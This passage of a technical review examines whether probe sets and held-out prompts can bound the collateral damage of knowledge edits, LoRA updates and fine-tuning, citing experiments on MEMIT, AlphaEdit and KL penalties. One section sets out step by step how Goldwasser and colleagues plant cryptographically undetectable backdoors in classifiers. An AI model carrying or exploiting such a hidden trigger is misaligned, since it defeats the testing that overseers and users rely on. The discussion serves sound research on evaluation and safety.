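| Smallest LoRA update, 3 million numbers of 16 bits | 48,000,000 | about 33,000% |

Even in favourable cases, establishing a given limit takes far fewer held-out prompts than probes. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7,987-bit adapter for writing database queries on 2.5 million prompts. If an update of that size showed no change on 2.5 million probes, the uniform bound would be 0.22%. About 1,400 held-out prompts would give the same limit.

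Compressing an update can also reduce performance. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), a heavily compressed model had a guaranteed error of at most 12.12 bits per token, better than the 15.62 of random guessing, and a measured error of 10.53. The uncompressed model predicted text much better, with a measured error of 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous because it was worse than random guessing.

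A vacuous bound is not evidence of damage, though. Langford proves that a uniform bound can't be improved much in general without extra information about the problem, but such information can tighten the bound enormously. For example, if every update in H behaved identically, the limit for held-out prompts would apply to all of them. The null-space algebra provides such information, because all updates that satisfy an exact constraint agree on every input whose keys lie within the probes' span.

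### When use differs from the probes

All these limits concern the reference distribution, and people may use the model differently. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in the reference distribution and P(x) its probability in actual use. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study the ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), known as the density ratio. The rate of change in use is the sum of P(x), or w(x)Q(x), over all inputs whose response changed. If w(x) is never larger than M, then

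rate of change in use ≤ M × rate of change in the reference distribution.

Suppose letters about flood claims make up 0.3% of the reference prompts but 15% of requests after a wet winter, a density ratio of 50. If a test on 1,000 reference prompts finds no changed responses, the result is still consistent with a 0.3% rate of change on the reference prompts, and the rate in use could be as high as 15%. This happens if the model has lost only the ability to write flood letters.

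A limit based on the largest ratio can be needlessly loose when very few inputs have that ratio. Suppose a skill accounts for one reference prompt in 100 million and one request in 10,000, while everything else is about equally common in both. M is then 10,000, and the limit of 0.3% becomes a useless 3,000%. Cortes and colleagues give learning guarantees that depend instead on the average of w², which can be moderate even when some ratios are huge. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate of change in use is at most the square root of the product of that average and the rate in the reference distribution. Here the average is about 2, so the limit is √(2 × 0.003), or 7.7%.

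Large ratios are likely with text because it varies in many ways at once. If 100 independent features each appear in 50% of reference prompts and 55% of requests, the ratio for a request with all of them is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove that, for comparisons between treated and untreated groups, the assumption that such ratios stay within fixed limits becomes more restrictive as the number of measured characteristics grows.

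For an input that the reference distribution never produces, Q(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so no number of reference prompts gives a bound. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems. A guarantee would need an assumption that connects the missing inputs to the sampled ones, for example that the missing inputs' keys lie within the probes' span. But Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how two distributions are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

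A team with access to real requests has better options. It can estimate the density ratio from unlabelled samples of both distributions, using a cut-off to control extreme values, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) does. A simpler option is to test the final model on a fresh sample of those requests, where the ordinary limits apply and no density ratio is needed.

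Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialised models on the other three subjects, with 4,096 problems per test. Because they had chosen the models without using these problems, the guaranteed accuracy did not depend on the size of the update, and their formula subtracts only about 2.4 points from the measured accuracy. In nine of the twelve tests, the guaranteed accuracy was above the original model's measured accuracy. This is good evidence that narrow training can leave other skills intact, but it covers only the skills the researchers tested.

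### Differences that no test can find

A hostile developer can defeat testing altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. The construction uses digital signatures, which a secret key produces and a public key checks.

1. The developer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
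2. On almost every input the check fails, and the classifier gives its usual answer.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the developer chose.
4. Anyone with the secret key can add a valid signature through slight changes to an input, for instance in the last digits of the requested loan amount.

The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption on which most of modern cryptography depends. If they do, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, however it chooses its queries. The two classifiers would almost certainly agree on a billion held-out probes, but the developer could still change the answer for any customer who paid for a signature.

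Inspecting the weights might expose this backdoor, because the construction does not hide the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors for some simple networks with random first-layer weights that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. Those proofs depend on more specific assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems.

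This worst case is much less relevant to accidental damage. The backdoor works because nobody without the key can produce an input that triggers it. Anyone who thinks of an ordinary rare skill can test it by prompting the two models and comparing their responses. The hard part is thinking of the skill, or drawing enough prompts to include it by chance.

Ordinary training also uses no secret key and isn't designed to conceal what it changes. Skills share weights, so an update that destroys a rare skill should usually disturb some common behaviour too. If every such update also changed 1% of ordinary responses, 300 held-out prompts would reveal a change with 95% probability, and 1,000 would almost always reveal one. By this argument, a small sample can protect against the loss of skills that none of its prompts test.

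Bayesian statistics can incorporate such knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred in the data, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can disagree. After 1,000 prompts without a change, two common neutral assumptions give upper limits of 0.30% and 0.19%. If a team's experience with similar updates counted as another 9,000 unchanged prompts, the limit would fall to 0.03%, but most of that confidence would depend on the claim that the earlier updates were similar.

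The claim is harder to defend when training includes a probe set. Constraining the model's responses on the probes suppresses damage there and on similar inputs, but the model can still change elsewhere. This can make the remaining damage narrower and harder to detect from the reference distribution. Held-out prompts from that distribution would then miss much of the damage, so the team also needs prompts from other sources.

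## Experiments in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing is the most direct test of hard constraints, because an edit changes only one weight matrix in each of a few layers. If the team with the insurance letters needs its model to name a new regulator, an editing method can write that fact directly into the weights and use a probe set to limit the effect on everything else.

### How an editor changes a fact

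Most editors follow the same steps.

1. Find the layers that store the fact. Researchers add noise to the words that name the subject, then restore the original activations piece by piece and see where the right answer returns.
2. Choose a new value. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix's output for the subject until the model gives the new answer.
3. Compute a weight change that maps the subject's key to the new value while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

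The probe set usually enters at the third step. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and R the difference between the values the editor wants and those the matrix now gives. MEMIT, a widely used editor that can insert thousands of facts at once, applies a soft penalty:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ sets how heavily changes on the probe keys K₀ count. Because the formula inverts K₀K₀ᵀ, the update mostly avoids directions that the probe keys use heavily. AlphaEdit replaces this penalty with a projection:

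Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + λI)⁻¹

P is the null-space projector, Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix. Fang and colleagues added the term λI, which penalises the size of the update equally in all directions, to keep the calculation stable. P is the only part of this formula that depends on the probe set.

Both editors usually take K₀ from Wikipedia, but papers describe the details differently. Fang and colleagues give AlphaEdit's threshold as 0.01, while Liu and colleagues, who designed the later editor BetaEdit, give it as 0.02. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sample as 100,000 English Wikipedia articles, or about 55 million tokens, rather than 100,000 facts.

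Kwon and colleagues average over tokens when they compute K₀K₀ᵀ, which they say earlier editing methods also do. A fixed threshold can therefore leave rare material unprotected even when the sample contains it.

### AlphaEdit's original results

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit mainly on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, such as that Lower Assam is in Romania. They applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and their measures included efficacy and specificity. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. Specificity is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edited one.

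On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% specificity, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On the older model GPT-J, the two methods were nearly equal in efficacy (99.8% for AlphaEdit and 98.6% for MEMIT), but AlphaEdit still had higher specificity, at 75.5% compared with 63.6%.

Both editors affected similar facts. AlphaEdit lowered specificity on Llama-3-8B by more than 21 points, from 89.5% before editing. This is consistent with the algebra, which protects a neighbouring fact only to the extent that its keys lie in the span of the protected keys.

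Fang and colleagues tested general ability with six language tasks, including MMLU, sentiment classification and judgements of grammar. AlphaEdit's scores on Llama-3-8B held up through 3,000 edits, while the other editors' scores were approaching zero after 2,000. Fang and colleagues concluded that projection also protects abilities learned from the same kind of text as the preserved facts. This is narrower than claiming that projection preserves all abilities, and none of the six tasks involved writing code or working through a mathematics problem.

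### Leakage on the probes themselves

Liu and colleagues checked whether AlphaEdit keeps even the responses on its own probes. They measured what they call knowledge leakage, the overall size of the change in the matrix's outputs on K₀:

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, this measure rose steadily for AlphaEdit instead of staying at zero, with or without the term that protects earlier edits. It was often higher for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT.

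AlphaEdit's hard constraint leaks more than MEMIT's soft penalty because it covers fewer directions. MEMIT penalises changes in every direction that the probes use, even those they use only slightly. AlphaEdit drops this penalty in all directions below the threshold. Each of these directions matters little to the probes, but there are thousands of them, and large updates can accumulate there.

Leakage doesn't predict lost ability well, though. In Fang and colleagues' tests, MEMIT ruined general performance well before AlphaEdit did, the opposite of what we would expect from their leakage. Leakage is the sum of changes over all the probes, and it doesn't distinguish changes that alter an answer from those that have no effect in later layers.

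The total size of the weight change may be a better guide. Liu and colleagues found that protecting earlier edits, which one would expect to help only those edits, also preserved the model's MMLU score. They argue that edits with overlapping keys otherwise accumulate in the same directions. In their runs without this protection, the total weight change grew much faster and the model eventually broke down completely.

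Cruder ways to limit the growth, such as doubling MEMIT's penalty or replacing the keys of earlier edits with random ones, helped somewhat but made the edits less successful. BetaEdit combines projection, the restored penalty on probe responses and protection for earlier edits, and Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

### Beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran Fang and colleagues' code on the same models and then kept editing. At 2,000 edits, their results closely matched the original figures, with 99.3% efficacy and 69.0% specificity on Llama-3-8B. General performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and began to decline in several tests after about 5,000.

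Llama-3-8B, the strongest model, lost the most. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible continuations, declined gradually. GPT-J and GPT2-XL changed less on several of these tests, but their scores were often low to begin with.

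Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama-3-8B's score stayed steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The edits concerned ordinary facts, such as where a place is, so a team could damage its model's refusals without editing anything related to safety. Encyclopedia articles contain few, if any, examples of an assistant refusing a request, so they are unlikely to protect this behaviour.

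The exact breaking point is uncertain. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models, about chance for a test that compares two answers. At 10,000 edits, it rose to 69% on Llama-3-8B and 98% on GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation was faulty.

Another warning sign appeared much earlier, after 2,000 edits, when the models produced incoherent text even though their efficacy and specificity matched the published figures. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the code that generates text. Replacing it largely fixed the unedited models' output, but the edited models remained incoherent. The researchers could not determine whether the remaining fault came from the software or the edits. Efficacy and specificity only compare the probabilities of short answers, so a model can do well on both and still write badly.

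AlphaEdit also failed on two newer architectures. Its efficacy was 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma-2, and on a second set of questions Gemma-2's specificity fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. A likely cause for Gemma-2 is that the model rescales the output of each edited block, while AlphaEdit computes its change as if it would pass through unaltered.

### Whether the projection does the protecting

Fang and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's stability to the projection, and they have some direct evidence for this. When they added the projection to older editors, including MEMIT, scores for general ability rose by 43% on average.

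Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, on Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions in the edited matrices exceeded the projector's default threshold. The projector was therefore almost the identity matrix and left most updates nearly unchanged. Removing it hardly changed efficacy, specificity or success on paraphrased questions over most of the range of penalty strengths tested.

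Removing P from AlphaEdit's formula leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λI)⁻¹

which contains no reference data at all. By these three measures, then, an editor with no probe set did about as well as one with a very large sample of Wikipedia.

The penalty on the size of the update mattered far more. With λ at 0.00001, updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 0.0001 updates still had large spikes, but from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. The exact strength made little difference between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three edit measures varied by less than 2 points on each of three models.

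Yang and colleagues also strengthened the projection by lowering its threshold. Specificity improved, but the model learned far fewer of the new facts. The removed directions evidently carried information needed for the edits.

The knowledge editor FisherEdit penalizes the size of weight changes, more heavily for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive, much as elastic weight consolidation does. It estimates this sensitivity from 1,000 MMLU questions. On Llama-3-8B, specificity after about 1,000 edits was 75.7%, compared with 72.2% when the penalty was the same for all weights.

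A much smaller sample gave a good part of this gain. In a separate set of runs, specificity was 75.1% with 1,000 questions, 73.5% with 100 and 74.2% with 50. The scores varied, but even 50 questions gave better specificity than none. FisherEdit's score also stayed stable on HumanEval, which tests models on writing short Python programs, while AlphaEdit's dropped noticeably. MMLU does not involve writing programs, so a small probe set helped to protect a skill it did not test. But this result covers only about 1,000 edits, and the test without a projector did not include HumanEval.

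In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that reference data can do harm. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject. The edited models often recalled a new fact when given the original statement to complete, but not when asked for it in a question or an instruction.

Rewording a prompt shifts the subject's key slightly. MEMIT's formula inverts K₀K₀ᵀ, so it amplifies the parts of that shift in directions that are rare in the reference text. In tests with 200 examples on Qwen2.5-7B, the average shift in output was 26.1, slightly more than 23.3, the most the output could shift without losing the new facts. Replacing the reference data with the identity matrix reduced the average shift to 17.4.

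*Beyond the Covariance Trap* also argues that the replacement is safe for other facts, because the keys of different subjects are already nearly perpendicular. It reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between them, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. If K₁ᵀk is close to zero for an unrelated key k, an edit hardly changes the output for k, even without a probe set.

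That argument is convincing for a handful of edits but weaker for thousands. If each edit changes the output for an unrelated key by 4% of the change it makes on its own key, and these disturbances point in random directions, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 1,000 edits it would be about 1.3 times the change a single edit makes on its own key, and after 20,000 about 5.7 times. Similarity between subjects is also weak evidence about the keys a model uses for arithmetic or code.

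### What the reference text leaves out

Kwon and colleagues tested those abilities directly. They started from the fact that the reference text enters the editing formulas only through K₀K₀ᵀ, or its average over tokens, which they call the covariance C. Two collections of text with the same covariance would therefore give identical edits, whatever their subject matter.

They also prove that a more elaborate cost wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the cost of a weight change combines the covariance of the inputs with a second matrix, G, which describes how much each output matters to the model's predictions. Among all updates that achieve the new facts exactly, the cheapest is

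Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

and G has dropped out. The requirement ΔK₁ = R already fixes the outputs for the edited keys, so the only remaining freedom is in how the update treats other inputs.

This formula also shows how an edit can damage a skill that the reference text barely involves. For example, a matrix might have three input directions, one for encyclopedic prose, one for code and one that no skill needs. An edit adds a single fact with the key (1, 1, 1). The table gives the change in output for an input of length 1 along each direction, as a percentage of the change for the fact's own key.

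| Average squared components in the reference text | Change for prose | Change for code | Change in the unused direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.005% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0.02, 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The first reference text is plain prose, so the editor treats the direction used for code the same way as the unused direction and puts half of the edit into each. A reference text of plain prose therefore pushes edits towards skills it doesn't contain. Adding a little code to the reference text removes nearly all of the damage, because changing the unused direction now disturbs the model's responses to that text less than changing the code direction does. Which skills the reference text covers can therefore matter much more than their proportions, provided that some directions really are unused.

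Kwon and colleagues ran a practical test on OLMo-2, whose training data is public. They estimated one covariance from Wikipedia and another from a mixture that matched the training data, which was 95.4% web text, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. They estimated a third from text the model generated. They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT.

| Score (%) | Before editing | Wikipedia | Training mixture | Self-generated text |
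|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.3 | 35.2 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 39.0 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 83.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 71.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| New answers recalled | – | 82.9 | 78.7 | 76.7 |

The choice of reference text had little effect on the general benchmarks but a large effect on mathematics. The model also recalled fewer of the new answers when the reference text was broader.

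The evidence for code is less clear. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain from 14.0% to 23.8% is only 16 problems. Using a different sample of Wikipedia alone gave 23.2%, so most of the improvement can't be due to the code in the training mixture. On GSM8K, which has over a thousand problems, the mixture gained 13.3 points and the second Wikipedia sample gained only 2.6.

A small probe set drawn from the training mixture protected mathematics better than a much larger one drawn only from Wikipedia, so size doesn't explain the result. Kwon and colleagues built the mixture's covariance from 100,000 tokens of each source, or half a million in total, which is less than 1% of the 55 million tokens in the standard Wikipedia sample. The protection didn't last, though, and after 5,000 edits the GSM8K score was 5.1% with the training mixture, 3.0% with self-generated text and 0.9% with Wikipedia.

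### Letting the model write its own probes

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Kwon and colleagues recommend using text generated by the model being edited. They produce 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, which takes about two hours per model. Each passage begins with one token chosen at random from the vocabulary, and the model generates the rest. These passages differ from anchors made entirely of random tokens, which researchers have tried in fine-tuning.

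The random first token makes the generated passages more varied. When OLMo-2 started from only its usual beginning-of-text marker, more than half of the passages opened as an assistant's reply to a user. With a random first token, the model also wrote source code, stories, quiz questions and passages in other languages. Average scores for preserved ability rose from 0.544 to 0.607. Starting from two, three or four random tokens gave slightly lower scores than starting from one.

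Kwon and colleagues argue that self-generated text can beat even the original training mixture, because later instruction tuning changes how a model uses its activations. The OLMo-2 results support a weaker claim, since the two sources were practically tied on mathematics after 2,000 edits and the training mixture was slightly ahead after 5,000.

The largest gain came from AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits applied all at once, it scored 79.9% with self-generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia. Many of the edits failed at this scale, and with Wikipedia the model predicted only 39% of the new answers' tokens correctly. A run with 5,000 edits gives a more useful comparison. Using self-generated text instead of Wikipedia lowered recall of the new answers from 81% to 73% but raised GSM8K accuracy from 12.4% to 74.6%.

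The GSM8K test required the final answer in an exact format. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score could mean that the model had lost the ability to reason, or only that it had stopped formatting its answers correctly. In the second case, its reasoning ability might survive as latent knowledge.

All of these benchmarks also test common skills. Even 100,000 generated passages could easily miss a much rarer skill. Kwon and colleagues warn that the problem would be worse for a model whose outputs have become very uniform, because it might rarely use its specialised abilities when it writes freely.

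### Why the studies disagree

Kwon and colleagues found that the choice of reference data was decisive, while Yang and colleagues and *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found that an editor could largely do without reference data. Their conclusions conflict more than their results do, because the experiments measured different outcomes on different models.

The next table gives Kwon and colleagues' results for AlphaEdit after 5,000 sequential edits. Before editing, GSM8K scores were 77.3% for OLMo-2, 77.8% for Llama-3.1 and 88.2% for Qwen3.

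| Model | Reference text | New answers recalled (%) | Specificity (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Wikipedia | 72.5 | 60.5 | 73.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Self-generated | 85.2 | 45.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia | 82.9 | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-generated | 78.4 | 43.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-generated | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 |

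The reference text made almost no difference to mathematics performance on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1. Yang and colleagues found that removing the projector from AlphaEdit had little effect on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1. This is consistent with Kwon and colleagues' results.

Measures of edit quality can miss the loss of other skills. With Wikipedia as the reference text, Qwen3 lost its mathematical ability but still recalled 81% of the new answers, and its specificity was 20 points higher than with self-generated text. A team that looked only at specificity would therefore have chosen Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues reported only efficacy, paraphrases and specificity when they removed the projector, so their test could have missed a similar loss. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* measured recall of edited facts under different wordings, which is an even less direct measure of mathematical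 or coding ability.

The effect of the choice of text also depends on the number of edits. On Qwen3, after 1,000 sequential edits, the GSM8K score was 82.1% with Wikipedia and 85.6% with self-generated text, a gap small enough to overlook. After 2,000 edits, the scores were 55.4% and 80.6%. Yang and colleagues stopped at about 1,000 edits.

The projectors may also have differed in how many directions they blocked. Yang and colleagues studied the default threshold. Kwon and colleagues chose a threshold for each model from values between 0.0005 and 0.02, and the lower values block many more directions. A projector that blocks thousands of directions can depend much more on the text used to build it than one that blocks only a few dozen.

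The results are clearer for MEMIT's soft penalty. With 2,000 edits applied at once, GSM8K scores were higher with self-generated text on all three models, by 6 points on Qwen3, 13 on OLMo-2 and 34 on Llama-3.1. Yang and colleagues' finding about AlphaEdit's projector doesn't extend to this penalty.

Researchers could settle much of the remaining dispute by running AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B for 5,000 edits without the projector, keeping the penalty on update size, and measuring the GSM8K score. If the score were no better than with a projector built from Wikipedia, that would indicate that a suitable probe set helps preserve capabilities. If it matched the score with a projector built from self-generated text, the case for needing reference data would be much weaker.

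### Looser constraints and other languages

Ikram and colleagues base CrispEdit on curvature because they consider constraints on activations too strict. Yang and colleagues agree that AlphaEdit blocks useful update directions, but they think CrispEdit does too, because it also uses a hard cut-off. FisherEdit penalizes changes to sensitive weights without forbidding any direction.

Kwon and colleagues' proof that G drops out applies only when the penalty separates into one factor for inputs and one for outputs, and when the edits must reach their targets exactly. FisherEdit assigns each weight its own penalty, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from looking at outputs there. Both newer methods still take their measurements from reference data, so they can reduce unnecessary restrictions but can't make up for gaps in what that data covers.

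Other languages are an obvious place to look for such gaps. The standard Wikipedia sample is in English, so an editor that relies on it could treat a direction used mainly for French or Indonesian as nearly empty. OLMo-2's self-generated passages included some French, which should help. But Kwon and colleagues' six benchmarks are all in English, so they don't test whether an edited model can still write in other languages.

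## Experiments in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike knowledge editing, often change every layer over hundreds of steps, which makes exact constraints hard to maintain. Most of these experiments use soft penalties, while others leave training unconstrained and use a small sample only to measure how much the model has changed.

### Predicting losses from the new task alone

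The best result for small samples comes from *RL's Razor*, where the sample contained no examples of the skills at risk. The study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere. The researchers used the same prompts for both methods to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on success, with no KL penalty.

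They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task. To measure what each version had forgotten, they used six benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, WinoGrande, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions) and IFEval (which tests following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit).

Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them as the new skill improved, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

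The researchers found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting under either method, but the size and sparsity of the weight change did not. For the language models, a quadratic curve fitted to this divergence had an R² of 0.71, meaning it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The R² was 0.96 for a toy three-layer network that first learned to classify pictures of clothes and tell odd digits from even ones, and was then trained further on digits alone.

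The researchers also used the toy network to test whether staying close to the original outputs causes less forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so they could choose among many correct labels. They worked out which ones were closest to the original network's outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In this setting, staying close to the original outputs mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

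If the same relationship held everywhere, the team with the insurance letters could compare its two models on letter prompts alone and estimate the damage to skills it had never listed.

### Retests of the KL result

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. It then measured how far scores fell on average across the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning on MMLU raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the other scores by 38.5 points on average. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the average of the other scores.

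KL divergence was a weaker predictor, though, with a correlation of 0.52 across 18 runs of two smaller models. The small sample of 100 examples is probably not the main reason. Divergences for Countdown ran into the hundreds, while those for the other two tasks stayed below 62. One Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while one Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 on MMLU and lost 14 points.

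Within each task, the published figures give higher correlations, at 0.75 for following instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two, with six runs per task. A team could therefore use KL divergence to compare versions of a model trained on the same task, but it couldn't rely on a safe threshold from another task.

Even within a task, much of the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting comes from the wide gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The study included two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and one on the model's own correct answers. The kind with the higher divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from the more damaging supervised fine-tuning, but it poorly predicted which kind of supervised fine-tuning would cause more forgetting.

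Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran another retest in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, training models on documents instead of tasks. One corpus, KUP, contains 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models had learned. The other, BioASQ, contains 3,226 biomedical documents. For two models, they compared KL divergence on the training text with declines in instruction following and mathematics.

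| Corpus | Model | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (KUP) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| News (KUP) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models that had moved further on the training text tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it must reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight does. The results do not support a general law, but they are too weak to refute one.

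### A KL penalty on the training text

Padmanabhan and colleagues also used KL divergence as a soft penalty during fine-tuning, and they describe the penalty's strength as relatively high. The table shows accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B on the news corpus. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty | With a lower learning rate |
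|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news | 15.5 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Mathematics | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 45.2 |
| Instruction following | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| Writing programs | 78.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| BBH | 53.7 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics score by 25 points, and the penalty prevented only 3 points of that loss. BBH scores barely fell with or without the penalty, so a team that checked only BBH would have missed the drop in mathematics.

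Lowering the learning rate preserved 21 of the 25 points, but the model learned less of the news. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the lower rate, because Padmanabhan and colleagues chose it from a range of rates on the basis that the model lost no more than about five points in mathematics, instruction following and programming.

The penalty's effect was also inconsistent. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on the news lowered its mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. Training the same model on the biomedical corpus with the penalty still lowered its mathematics score by 9 points, and the model answered no more biomedical questions correctly than before.

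Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had gained most from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Fine-tuning seemed to push the models back towards their state before post-training.

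This pattern suggests why a penalty on news text protected mathematics so poorly. A raw model and an assistant probably predict the next word of a news article in much the same way, even if only the assistant solves mathematics problems well. Fine-tuning could therefore move the assistant a long way back towards the raw model without changing its responses to the articles much. Mathematics would then have a very high coefficient in the transfer-coefficient theorem.

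Padmanabhan and colleagues preserved more of the model's capabilities with the same documents by changing what it learned from them. In their method, a frozen copy of the original model reads the beginning of an article and predicts the next sentence. The model in training sees only that sentence and learns to make the same predictions without the beginning. Its entire objective is to match the original model, so no separate penalty competes with learning the text. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 44.2% on questions about the news and still scored 44.3% in mathematics, without any mathematics in its training data. They selected this version under the same five-point limit, so it should be compared with the model trained at the lower learning rate, which preserved about as much mathematics but scored 8 points less on the news.

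The usual KL penalty may also not be why reinforcement learning preserves a model's other skills. *Retaining by Doing* compared runs with and without the penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The researchers instead credit training on answers that the current model has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when they regenerated the training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

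### Losses that an average hides

Most of these studies report average losses or a few selected scores. Kumar and colleagues looked for the worst loss on any benchmark. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one narrow domain at a time: planning routes on a grid, answering questions about medical images or solving visual puzzles. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks outside these domains, covering science and mathematics, everyday scenes, charts, documents and counting.

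In one run, the smallest model improved from 3.5% to 70.8% at planning routes, but its accuracy on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell from 82.5% to 49.1%. The average score across the ten benchmarks other than route planning did not reveal this loss. It rose by 0.4% because the model had improved on other benchmarks.

The largest drop from reinforcement learning without added protection was 67%, on CountBenchQA, where the smallest model's score fell to 26.9% after training on medical images. The paper's abstract mentions this drop together with flat averages, but the average in that run also fell, by about 36%. Hidden losses were still common. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to qualify for comparison, 20 lost more than 20% on their worst benchmark even though their average change was better than −5%.

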